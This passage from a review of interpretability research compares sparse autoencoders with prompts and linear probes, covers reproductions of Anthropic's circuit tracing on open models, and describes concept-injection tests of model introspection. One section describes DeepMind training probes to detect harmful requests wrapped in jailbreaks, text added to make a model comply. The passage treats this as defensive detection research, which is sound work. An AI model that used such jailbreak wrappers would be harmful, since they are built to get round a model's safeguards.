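and an answer with a 0 anywhere gets 0, so a model that raves fluently about bridges and ignores the request earns nothing. The table gives averages over the four layers. The last column is the share of concepts on which a method beat the autoencoder's feature, with ties counted as half.

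| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) | Beat the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (light retraining of the model) | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by test | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
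| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested | – |

If the judge's marks are combined answer by answer, an answer that passes on all three counts scores between 1 and 2, and any other answer scores 0. The autoencoder's average of 0.165 then means that at most 17% of its answers passed on all three counts, while the average of 0.894 for prompting means that at least 45% of the prompted answers did. The gap was widest on the larger model, Gemma 2 9B, which followed prompts much better than the smaller one. At layer 20, prompts scored 1.075 and the autoencoder 0.191.

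The autoencoder did less badly against the other simple method, the difference of averages. That method beat it on 58.7% of concepts overall, but on only 52.2% at the later layer of the 9B model, which is close to a tie. The linear probe was nearly the best detector in the table but steered worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it.

Some of the autoencoder's poor results came from its feature labels. Choosing features by testing how well they detected a concept, instead of by their descriptions, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a good detector with a different label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend towards single words and that this partly explains the poor scores. They also had to use dictionaries trained on the base version of the 2B model to steer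 its chat version. Detection was easier than it sounds, since a method that only counts words scored 0.914. Prompting still steered the model better than the autoencoder did, and choosing better features made no difference to steering.

### Classifying text with a few features

Sparse autoencoders might be poorly suited to steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on classification, which should suit them better. If a sparse autoencoder really splits activations into meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses a few of those concepts should need fewer examples than one that uses raw activations, and misleading data should affect it less.

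The study used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, it trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The main results use Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B, and the core ones were repeated with Llama Scope. The baselines were five standard methods that used raw activations, each with ten settings to choose from.

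The "quiver of arrows" scoring rule copies what a sensible practitioner would do: try every available method, keep the one that does best on a set of validation examples, and then score it on the test set. The experiment measures whether adding the autoencoder's classifiers to the options improves the test score. Adding them can also lower it. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both sets, and the autoencoder's classifier scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on the test. The practitioner picks the autoencoder's classifier and loses 0.02 on the test.

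With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder's classifiers were selected by validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them among the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or making one class rare, but adding the autoencoder gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. Corrupting up to half the labels made the validation set unreliable, so the team compared one autoencoder classifier directly with a plain linear one. The autoencoder classifier showed no advantage.

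On eight tasks where the training and test data were different kinds of text, the plain classifier generalised better. One case shows why. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It also responded less to the phrase in every other language tested. The description was accurate for the text it was based on, but it would have led a user to expect a feature for the idea of a living room.

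#### Why Anthropic's result looked better

Anthropic reported in 2024 that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features slightly outperformed ones built on raw activations on a biology-related task. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result and tried to work out why. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's dataset, which they didn't have, was one of the few that favour autoencoders. In their standard set-up, where every method used only the last token of the text, classifiers built on autoencoder features did best on 2.2% of datasets.

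Kantamneni and colleagues found another possible reason in the baseline. Anthropic had recorded the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the text, which makes sense for features because a concept may come up only once. It had also taken the maximum of each raw number in the activations for the baseline, where a maximum means very little. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's maximum over the whole text for the autoencoder but only the last token for the baseline, and the autoencoder's win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline the whole text, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

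Most of the apparent advantage came from reading more of the text rather than from the dictionary. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, says that promising results kept disappearing once the team looked hard for a strong baseline, and that the team "really wanted SAEs to win".

### SAEBench's eight measures

Developers of new autoencoder designs usually judge them by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer designs were also better for classification. Across eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024, they found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

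SAEBench, whose results Neuronpedia hosts, asks the same question more widely. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues gave each of its more than 200 autoencoders eight kinds of test:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | Reconstruction and sparsity, such as loss recovered and L0 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can detect a known concept |
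| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature falls silent where a more specific one is active |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some features edits one fact about a thing and leaves its other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off features rids a classifier of a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one concept's features harms only the probe for that concept |
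| Unlearning | Whether switching off features removes a chosen body of knowledge from the model |

Better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction, did not reliably lead to better scores on the others. Matryoshka autoencoders are the clearest example. They nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. They did slightly worse than rival designs on the usual measures but much better on tests of whether features keep concepts separate, and their lead on those tests grew with dictionary size.

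SAEBench mainly ranks autoencoders against one another, though. The design at the top of its table may still lose to a linear probe.

### Google DeepMind changes priorities

Early in its work on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale them up and study their basic science. In March 2025 it announced that it was making basic research on them a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a long post of results they hadn't thought worth a paper.

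In their main experiment, they trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They chose this task because it matters to people outside interpretability and because they expected dictionaries to help. The harmful requests came with *jailbreaks*, text added around a request to get the model to comply. The team also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. The final test used text sources and two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, so a classifier that had only memorised superficial features of the training examples would fail.

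The linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on this final test. The best single feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together could fit it, but their scores fell more than the probe's on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on real chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

Part of the loss occurred before the team selected any features, because the autoencoder's reconstruction dropped information that linear probes needed mainly for unfamiliar requests. On those requests, a probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the real activations, or 0.039 lower with a dictionary adapted to chat. On familiar requests, the AUC was only about 0.002 lower with either dictionary.

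The team wrote that these results alone would not have changed its plans, but it also considered the AxBench and sparse-probing results and another group's failure to make a model forget dangerous knowledge by changing features. The few clear successes seemed to involve narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues guessed that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but said that the tool was not useless and that they would keep it. The same team published Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

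The three negative results are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Still, the two researchers had helped design improved sparse autoencoders, so they had more reason than most to hope for a good result. AxBench came from a different group, which thanked Nanda for advice on choosing features.

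#### Does a probing contest test the dictionary?

Sam Marks, a co-author of SAEBench, disputed the inference in the comments under DeepMind's post. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with every concept cleanly separated and none missing, might not beat a linear probe in this experiment. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, and that idea could be false however good the autoencoder is. He also argued that when a simpler method wins, the result often counts against interpretability tools in general.

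Another commenter made the related point that the model may represent something slightly different from harmful intent as the test defines it, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. The commenter argued that a probe would find whatever matches the labels, while an autoencoder would find the schmarmful feature, which is the one that someone trying to understand the model should care about.

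A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but that a large one suggested either the autoencoder had missed the right concept or the concept wasn't there. Neither side can settle this, because nobody has a perfect dictionary to run the experiment on.

### Choosing features by their effects

In AxBench, picking the feature that best detected a concept greatly raised the detection score but did not improve steering. Arad and colleagues offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They give each feature two scores based on the tokens that its direction promotes most directly. The *input score* is high if the feature is active on text containing those tokens, and the *output score* is high if strengthening the feature makes the model write them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered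 rather poorly, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

If that is right, AxBench's second variant selected features by the wrong property. Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time and tested only Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries, so the finding may not hold for other models.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They selected and relabelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. In Wu and colleagues' figures, LoRA averaged 0.615 and a prompt 0.894, so even a feature that matched LoRA would trail a prompt. Using supervision also weakens the case for autoencoders, whose attraction is that they find directions without labelled examples. Someone who has the examples can compute a difference of averages in seconds, and a fair rerun would give that method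 the same extra care.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with the target behaviour, the usual practice, is not the best way to select them. Features whose directions lie close to a linear probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked features, probably because the dictionary had split one concept among several features. The linear probe helped here to find the relevant features in the dictionary.

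### Known and unknown concepts

In all of these comparisons, researchers choose a concept in advance and test how well each method detects or produces it. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that this is the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. When the concept is known, labelled examples are easy to get, and supervised methods will usually perform better. An autoencoder is worth using when researchers hope to discover the concept, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions or an unknown predictor of patients' health.

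While preparing its data on harmful intent, DeepMind's team found a flaw with the help of a sparse autoencoder. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks, because some harmless requests were questions and all the harmful ones were commands. A linear probe would have learned this shortcut without anyone knowing. The team removed the shortcut, which improved the probe that then beat the autoencoder.

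But simpler methods can compete at discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder feature to find that, in a dataset of human and machine writing, the machine texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have reached the same conclusion with their ordinary linear classifier, which responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. Marks mentions that ordinary semantic search was a good baseline in an auditing exercise he helped run.

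This part of the dispute remains unsettled, partly because discovery is harder to score. One fair test might be to plant a known flaw in a dataset or model, give one group a dictionary and another only simpler tools, and count how many people in each group find the flaw in the same number of hours.

### Three claims and their verdicts

Several groups have confirmed on open-weight models that sparse autoencoder features are interpretable, in the sense that they are on average easier to describe than neurons. Nobody outside Anthropic could test this on Claude 3 Sonnet. A readable description can still mislead about what a feature covers, as the living-room feature shows. Autoencoders trained on random networks can also score well on interpretability, so a high score is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

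Sparse autoencoder features can steer a model, but a feature picked by its description usually fails. The anger feature in GPT-2 XL steered the model as Anthropic's demonstrations would lead one to expect, and features chosen for their effect on the output also work. On AxBench, at least five in six attempts to steer with a feature picked by its description scored 0 for expressing the concept, following the request or writing fluently.

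The evidence does not support the claim that sparse autoencoders are the best tool for a practical job when the concept is known beforehand. Prompts beat them at steering, and linear probes beat them at classification and at spotting harmful requests. Anthropic never made this claim in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so the negative results mostly count against hopes that other people based on the article. The claim is still open for finding things nobody thought to look for, where the DeepMind team expected sparse autoencoders to remain useful.

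## Reproducing circuit tracing on small open models

Comparisons with probes and prompts test features a few at a time, but in March 2025 Anthropic published two articles on how features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for graphing the steps between a prompt and the next token, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion article. By mid-June two outside groups had put their own graphs of open models online, and a library written by participants in an Anthropic fellowship let anyone make more.

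### From a prompt to a graph

The method begins by training a *cross-layer transcoder*. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ the list of feature strengths there, then

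$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{e}^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{d}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. Training reduces the imitation error at all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong features.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, produce shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each amplifying the one before, which the cross-layer graph replaced with features in layer 1. Shorter chains are easier to read, but they can hide what the model does. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features switched on a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. If the model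 does the same, the cross-layer graph shows the wrong mechanism.

The next step is to run the model with every MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's. Anthropic did this with an 18-layer research model and a transcoder of 10 million features. The altered model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong and easy ones that it predicted with at least 80% confidence.

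The substitute is a poor guide to the model because the two disagree half the time. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and reuse the attention patterns from the real model's run. These corrections make the output match the model's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

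With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its value before the threshold. The *attribution graph* shows these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the *error nodes*, which represent what the transcoder does not reproduce.

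Suppose, as a made-up example, that in an attribution graph 50% of the influence on the output "Austin" comes from features for Texas, 30% directly from the word "Dallas" and 20% from error nodes. The Texas features get 80% of their input from "Dallas" and 20% from error nodes. The route through Texas then carries $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ of the influence and the direct route carries 0.3, so 70% of the influence goes back to the prompt and 30% to errors. This 70% is the graph's *replacement score*. For one prompt that Anthropic displayed, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

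Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program prunes it to the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. A researcher then reads the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand, for example all those about Texas. Anthropic's team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case.

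The last step is to test the graph, which is still only a hypothesis about the real model, by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in that model. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because Anthropic's usual procedure holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, so changes in features before that point automatically agree with the graph. The researchers also tended to try several layers and keep the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's final output. In a broader check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

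### The claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Four of the claims based on it can be tested on other models.

| Claim | Example | What changed Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| It reasons in two steps, alongside a shortcut | The capital of the state containing Dallas | Replacing Texas features with California ones gave "Sacramento" |
| It adds numbers along parallel paths | 36 + 59 | Suppressing features for "ends in 6" gave 98 instead of 95 |
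| It shares features between languages | The opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | Replacing "antonym" features with "synonym" ones gave a synonym in each language |
| It chooses a rhyme before writing the line | A couplet ending in "rabbit" | Altering features at the line break changed the last word |

Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples came from that quarter. They offered the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist in certain contexts, but did not guarantee that they are common.

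### Who rebuilt the method

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the *circuit-tracer* library as Anthropic Fellows, and Anthropic released it in May 2025. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, the first authors on the two March articles, mentored them. All four co-wrote the workshop paper on the library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), so the library's demonstrations are not independent reproductions, but they do show that the method works on a model anyone can download.

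The library covers every step after the transcoder is trained. It can draw graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a free online GPU, and it has transcoders for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its first Gemma graphs used the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope.

EleutherAI wrote a separate library, Attribute. Goodfire rewrote the graph construction and pruning from Anthropic's description but used Anthropic's code to display the graphs. These are closer to independent re-implementations, although both groups later worked with Anthropic to assess the method.

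*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that visitors to Neuronpedia had made almost 5,000 graphs with circuit-tracer by 13 June. The count shows interest in the tool, but making a graph doesn't test anything until someone follows it up with an intervention.

Training the transcoders takes the most compute. *Circuit Tracing* estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,844 hours. Storage is also a problem, because saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 130 terabytes. EleutherAI's training code avoids this by computing activations as it goes, so it can't shuffle them.

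Anthropic had found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, but groups outside Anthropic had a different experience. Later in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research (the organisation behind Neuronpedia), EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) that leaving out the shuffling made training less stable but hardly affected the finished transcoder. They suspected that large batches reduce the need for shuffling, which would help any group without a hundred terabytes of disk space.

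The same researchers tested Anthropic's claim that cross-layer transcoders are better than per-layer ones. They trained several designs on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, and for GPT-2 they compared replacement scores on 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even against per-layer ones with as many parameters, though the gap wasn't dramatic.

They also found that imitating the original model more closely doesn't always give a better graph. After they trained one set of transcoders further to make the substituted model's predictions match the original's, the gap between their predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Transcoders with an added linear connection reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately, but on GPT-2 their graphs mostly scored worse.

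### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They drew the graph for the prompt about Dallas, read the features and found a group for Texas. In the graph for a prompt about Oakland, they found a group for California. They then intervened on layers 16 to 21 at the word "Dallas" in the first prompt, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value.

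| Next token | Before | | Next token | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | | the | 4.1% |

The result is good evidence that Gemma represents the state and uses it to predict the city. Forcing features to ten times their usual strength is crude, and a large enough change will alter almost any model's output, but a change in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

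*The Circuits Research Landscape* reports the same two steps in Gemma and the shortcut, a set of paths from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". The shortcut might explain why "Austin" kept a probability of 8.7% after the swap, since those paths don't pass through the Texas features. Incomplete suppression of the Texas features would have the same effect. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by suppressing the Texas features more and more strongly, without adding the California ones, and checking whether the probability of "Austin" levels off above zero.

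The reproduction confirms that Gemma 2 2B uses two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut on this prompt. The published swap covers one pair of cities, but readers can test others because the model, transcoder and code are public. A useful test would be to run the swap on the prompts Gemma answers correctly across the 50 states and report how often it produces the right capital.

The joint assessment describes the behaviours found in small models as often less "exciting" than those in Claude, partly because the smaller models can do less. Some of the findings are still new. Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark the end of a clause, which it uses to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". When researchers altered these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

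### Turning off Spanish

To test the claim about languages, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". Without intervention, the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph showed one group of features for basketball and sports and another for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their value throughout the text, the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics", which kept the topic of basketball but named the wrong team.

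This agrees with Anthropic's finding that Claude handles the language of an answer separately from its content. It also fits a more specific suggestion by Lindsey and colleagues that English is Claude's default and other languages require extra features, though one continuation by one model is weak evidence for it.

Anthropic's larger claim was that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares features across languages. In its three prompts about the opposite of "small", 20 of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual were active in all three languages. Across translated paragraphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than the 18-layer model did. Switching off Spanish in a single prompt doesn't test either result. So far, the separate language component has been reproduced in a small open model, but the degree of sharing still needs a test across several languages and model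 sizes.

### A mechanism somebody had already worked out

Reproducing Anthropic's examples doesn't show whether the method finds the right mechanism, because nobody knows for certain what the right one is. Goodfire chose a case for which earlier research had proposed a detailed mechanism. In 2023 Michael Hanna (later an author of circuit-tracer), Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model tends to predict two digits greater than 11. They traced this to particular MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

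Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, trained on 100 million tokens of public web text. It had 49,152 features for each of the model's 12 layers, or 589,824 in all, with an L0 of 79. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's token accuracy was 59%. Goodfire calls this consistent with Anthropic's 50%, but doesn't say in its post whether it excluded easy tokens, as Anthropic did, so the two figures may not be comparable.

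The team drew the graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely answers. They then fed the model about a hundred versions of the sentence with different starting years and calculated which answers each feature promoted for each year.

| Starting years on which the feature acts | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
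| 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30; it suppresses larger ones |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low numbers, the wrong direction for this task |
| Odd years | Even numbers |

The neurons identified in 2023 adjusted their output to the war's starting year, but Goodfire's first feature hardly does. It would promote 62 as the end year as readily for a war that began in 1790 as for one that began in 1711. Other features cover such a narrow range of numbers that they look like entries in a lookup table. The parity feature ranked sixth in influence on the answer "20", though it has nothing to do with comparing numbers. It is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

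Goodfire suggests that choosing features from one prompt brought in some that matter only for 1711, and that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture. The joint assessment adds that sparse training favors features active on few inputs, so a rule that covers all years may be split into many smaller ones. Another difficulty is that Goodfire judged each feature by its direct effect on the answer, using a technique designed for ordinary neurons. For several features, the results disagreed with the text that activated them most.

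The team also skipped the last step of Anthropic's method, altering features, so the features' roles in the greater-than task remain hypotheses. The result confirms that cross-layer transcoders pick out interpretable features relevant to a task, with far less manual work than the 2023 study needed. It only partly supports the claim that the graph shows the mechanism, because the graph shows a broadly similar mechanism in smaller and messier pieces.

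### Lookup tables and clocks

One of Anthropic's own examples, on addition, has the same problem. According to the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92, and another uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude has memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have.

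Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had proposed a different mechanism. They found that models represent numbers along a helix, which rises with the size of the number as it circles around. For the last digit, the circle works like a clock with ten hours, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324, which add up to 540. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180, the position of 5. A model that works this way could find the last digit of 6 + 9 without a lookup-table entry for that pair.

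A transcoder would probably report lookup features even if the model used a clock algorithm. Its training rewards accurate outputs from few active features and ignores the shape that numbers form in activation space. A dictionary with one feature for each pair of digits reproduces every answer without representing the circle. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which several Anthropic researchers co-wrote, says that transcoders can "shatter" such structures.

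Anthropic's methods article has a counter-argument, which is that no single feature or neuron can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step, so some intermediate stage has to exist in the model as well as in the transcoder. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both totals contain the same four amounts. If the feature is active on both sums that equal 5, it must also be active on at least one of the sums that don't. Outside work on ordinary neurons, where a transcoder can't have caused the result, also supports this. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", rough rules about size and remainders that jointly pick out the answer.

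The parallel paths are therefore well supported. The memorised table is less certain, because the same graph would appear whether the table is in Claude or in the transcoder. The argument about 1 + 4 shows that there must be an intermediate stage, but not that it is a list of digit pairs.

### One prompt at a time, with parts missing

An attribution graph covers a single run of a model. It can show how the model answered 57 + 39, but not a general rule for adding two numbers. The joint assessment notes that discoveries like the clock usually come from studying many related prompts together. Merging graphs from several prompts remained future work.

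The assessment also says that graphs often contain too many error nodes for anyone to trace the important steps. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, a user asks for malicious software in jumbled capital and lowercase letters, and Claude refuses. Almost every node on the jumbled words is an error node, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. The assessment gives no success rate for open models to compare with Anthropic's rate of one quarter, so it is hard to judge whether the method works better or worse on them.

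Fixing the attention patterns also limits what the graph can explain. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that earlier word, which is what an induction head explains. The 2025 method therefore misses the mechanism that made the 2022 article famous, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this, calling the case "a kind of regression". Anthropic has since published an extension that includes attention, but nobody had reproduced it on an open model when the joint assessment appeared. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead identifies the signals that make a head attend to a particular token, without using a replacement model.

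### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues claimed that Claude plans ahead. They asked it for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and Claude finished the second with "a starving rabbit". They had expected Claude to pick a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. But in the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

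Suppressing those features changed the last word and the earlier words that led up to it. Steering worked only at the line break. The team then forced features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the forced word in 70% of cases. The count may have been generous, since one of the successes they printed ends in "hare".

The forced words show that Claude can write towards a word it has been given, but not that it normally picks one for itself. The evidence that it does is the features that were active without any forcing, which the team found in only about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or Claude may not have planned.

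The reproductions on small models did not test this claim. Neither of the two case studies in the circuit-tracer paper involves poetry. The joint assessment looks at how models find rhymes, which is a different question. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with others for "-ent" itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model really combines separate features this way or the transcoder had split one rhyme feature into several.

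Testing whether an open model also plans its rhymes would start with finding one that rhymes reliably, because a model that can't rhyme has no rhymes to plan. The replicator would then look for features at the line break that match the word the model later writes, suppress them, and count how often the ending changes. Suppressing equally strong but unrelated features at the same token would show how often the ending changes just because the model was disturbed. The replicator should also report every poem they tried, because about half the poems tested on Claude showed no evidence of planning.

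## Testing claims made about a closed model

Anthropic has reported several abilities in Claude, such as rhyme planning, but outsiders can't download Claude's weights. If a replicator looks for one of these abilities in a smaller open model and finds nothing, the claim may be false or the test too weak, as with any failed reproduction. But the ability may also exist only in larger models. To find out which explanation is right, the replicator needs a test that would give a different result under each one.

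### Planning for a negative result

Weak tests often have too few trials. If Claude shows an ability in 20% of trials and a smaller model in 2%, the smaller model has a 36% chance of never showing it in 50 trials ($0.98^{50}$). With 300 trials, that chance falls to 0.2%.

Experiments that alter activations also need to be run at a range of strengths, because a small change may have no visible effect and a large one produces gibberish. They also need a *positive control*, a case where the effect must appear if the setup works. For example, a replicator who adds a direction for "bread" to a model's activations can first ask the model to talk freely. If it never mentions bread, the injection failed, and any later negative result is meaningless.

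The replicator should also count false alarms, which are trials where the ability seems to appear although nobody intervened. The replicator can then run the whole test on several sizes of the same model family to see whether the ability grows with model size.

| Result on the open models | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails | The test was too weak to bear on the claim |
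| The control works and the ability grows with size | The claim may hold only at scale |
| The control works and the ability is absent at every size | The claim is doubtful, unless it needs a model larger than any tested |
| The ability appears as often without the intervention | The measure produces the effect by itself |

A lab can always answer the third result by saying that only its biggest model has the ability. That answer is less convincing now that the largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

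### Injected thoughts in Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report on their own internal states. Asking them proves little, because they can imitate the many human descriptions of introspection in their training data. Lindsey therefore altered the model's activations himself and checked whether its report matched the change.

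To get a direction for "bread", he recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the direction to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The required order excludes cases where the model inferred the injection from what it had already written about bread.

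Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Choosing the best settings after seeing the results probably makes this figure slightly too high. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none, so the true rate could be a few percent, but not 20%.

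Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. The injection might make Claude say yes to any question, so he injected the same directions while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Claude did not say yes more often. Claude might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the concept. So he told Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. Claude noticed no random directions until they were as large as a concept direction at four times the usual strength, and then it noticed only 9 in 100.

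Lindsey called the ability highly unreliable and did not claim to know its mechanism. Because the two most capable models did best, he suggested that the ability might improve with general capability. Among the other Claude models, though, performance did not closely follow capability. Base models never beat their own false-alarm rates.

### Injected thoughts in open models

Neev Parikh published an open-source replication in November 2025. A month later, Theia Vogel reported the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel also found that smaller models that don't report an injection may still give "yes" a higher probability when one is present, which a replicator who counted only written answers would have missed.

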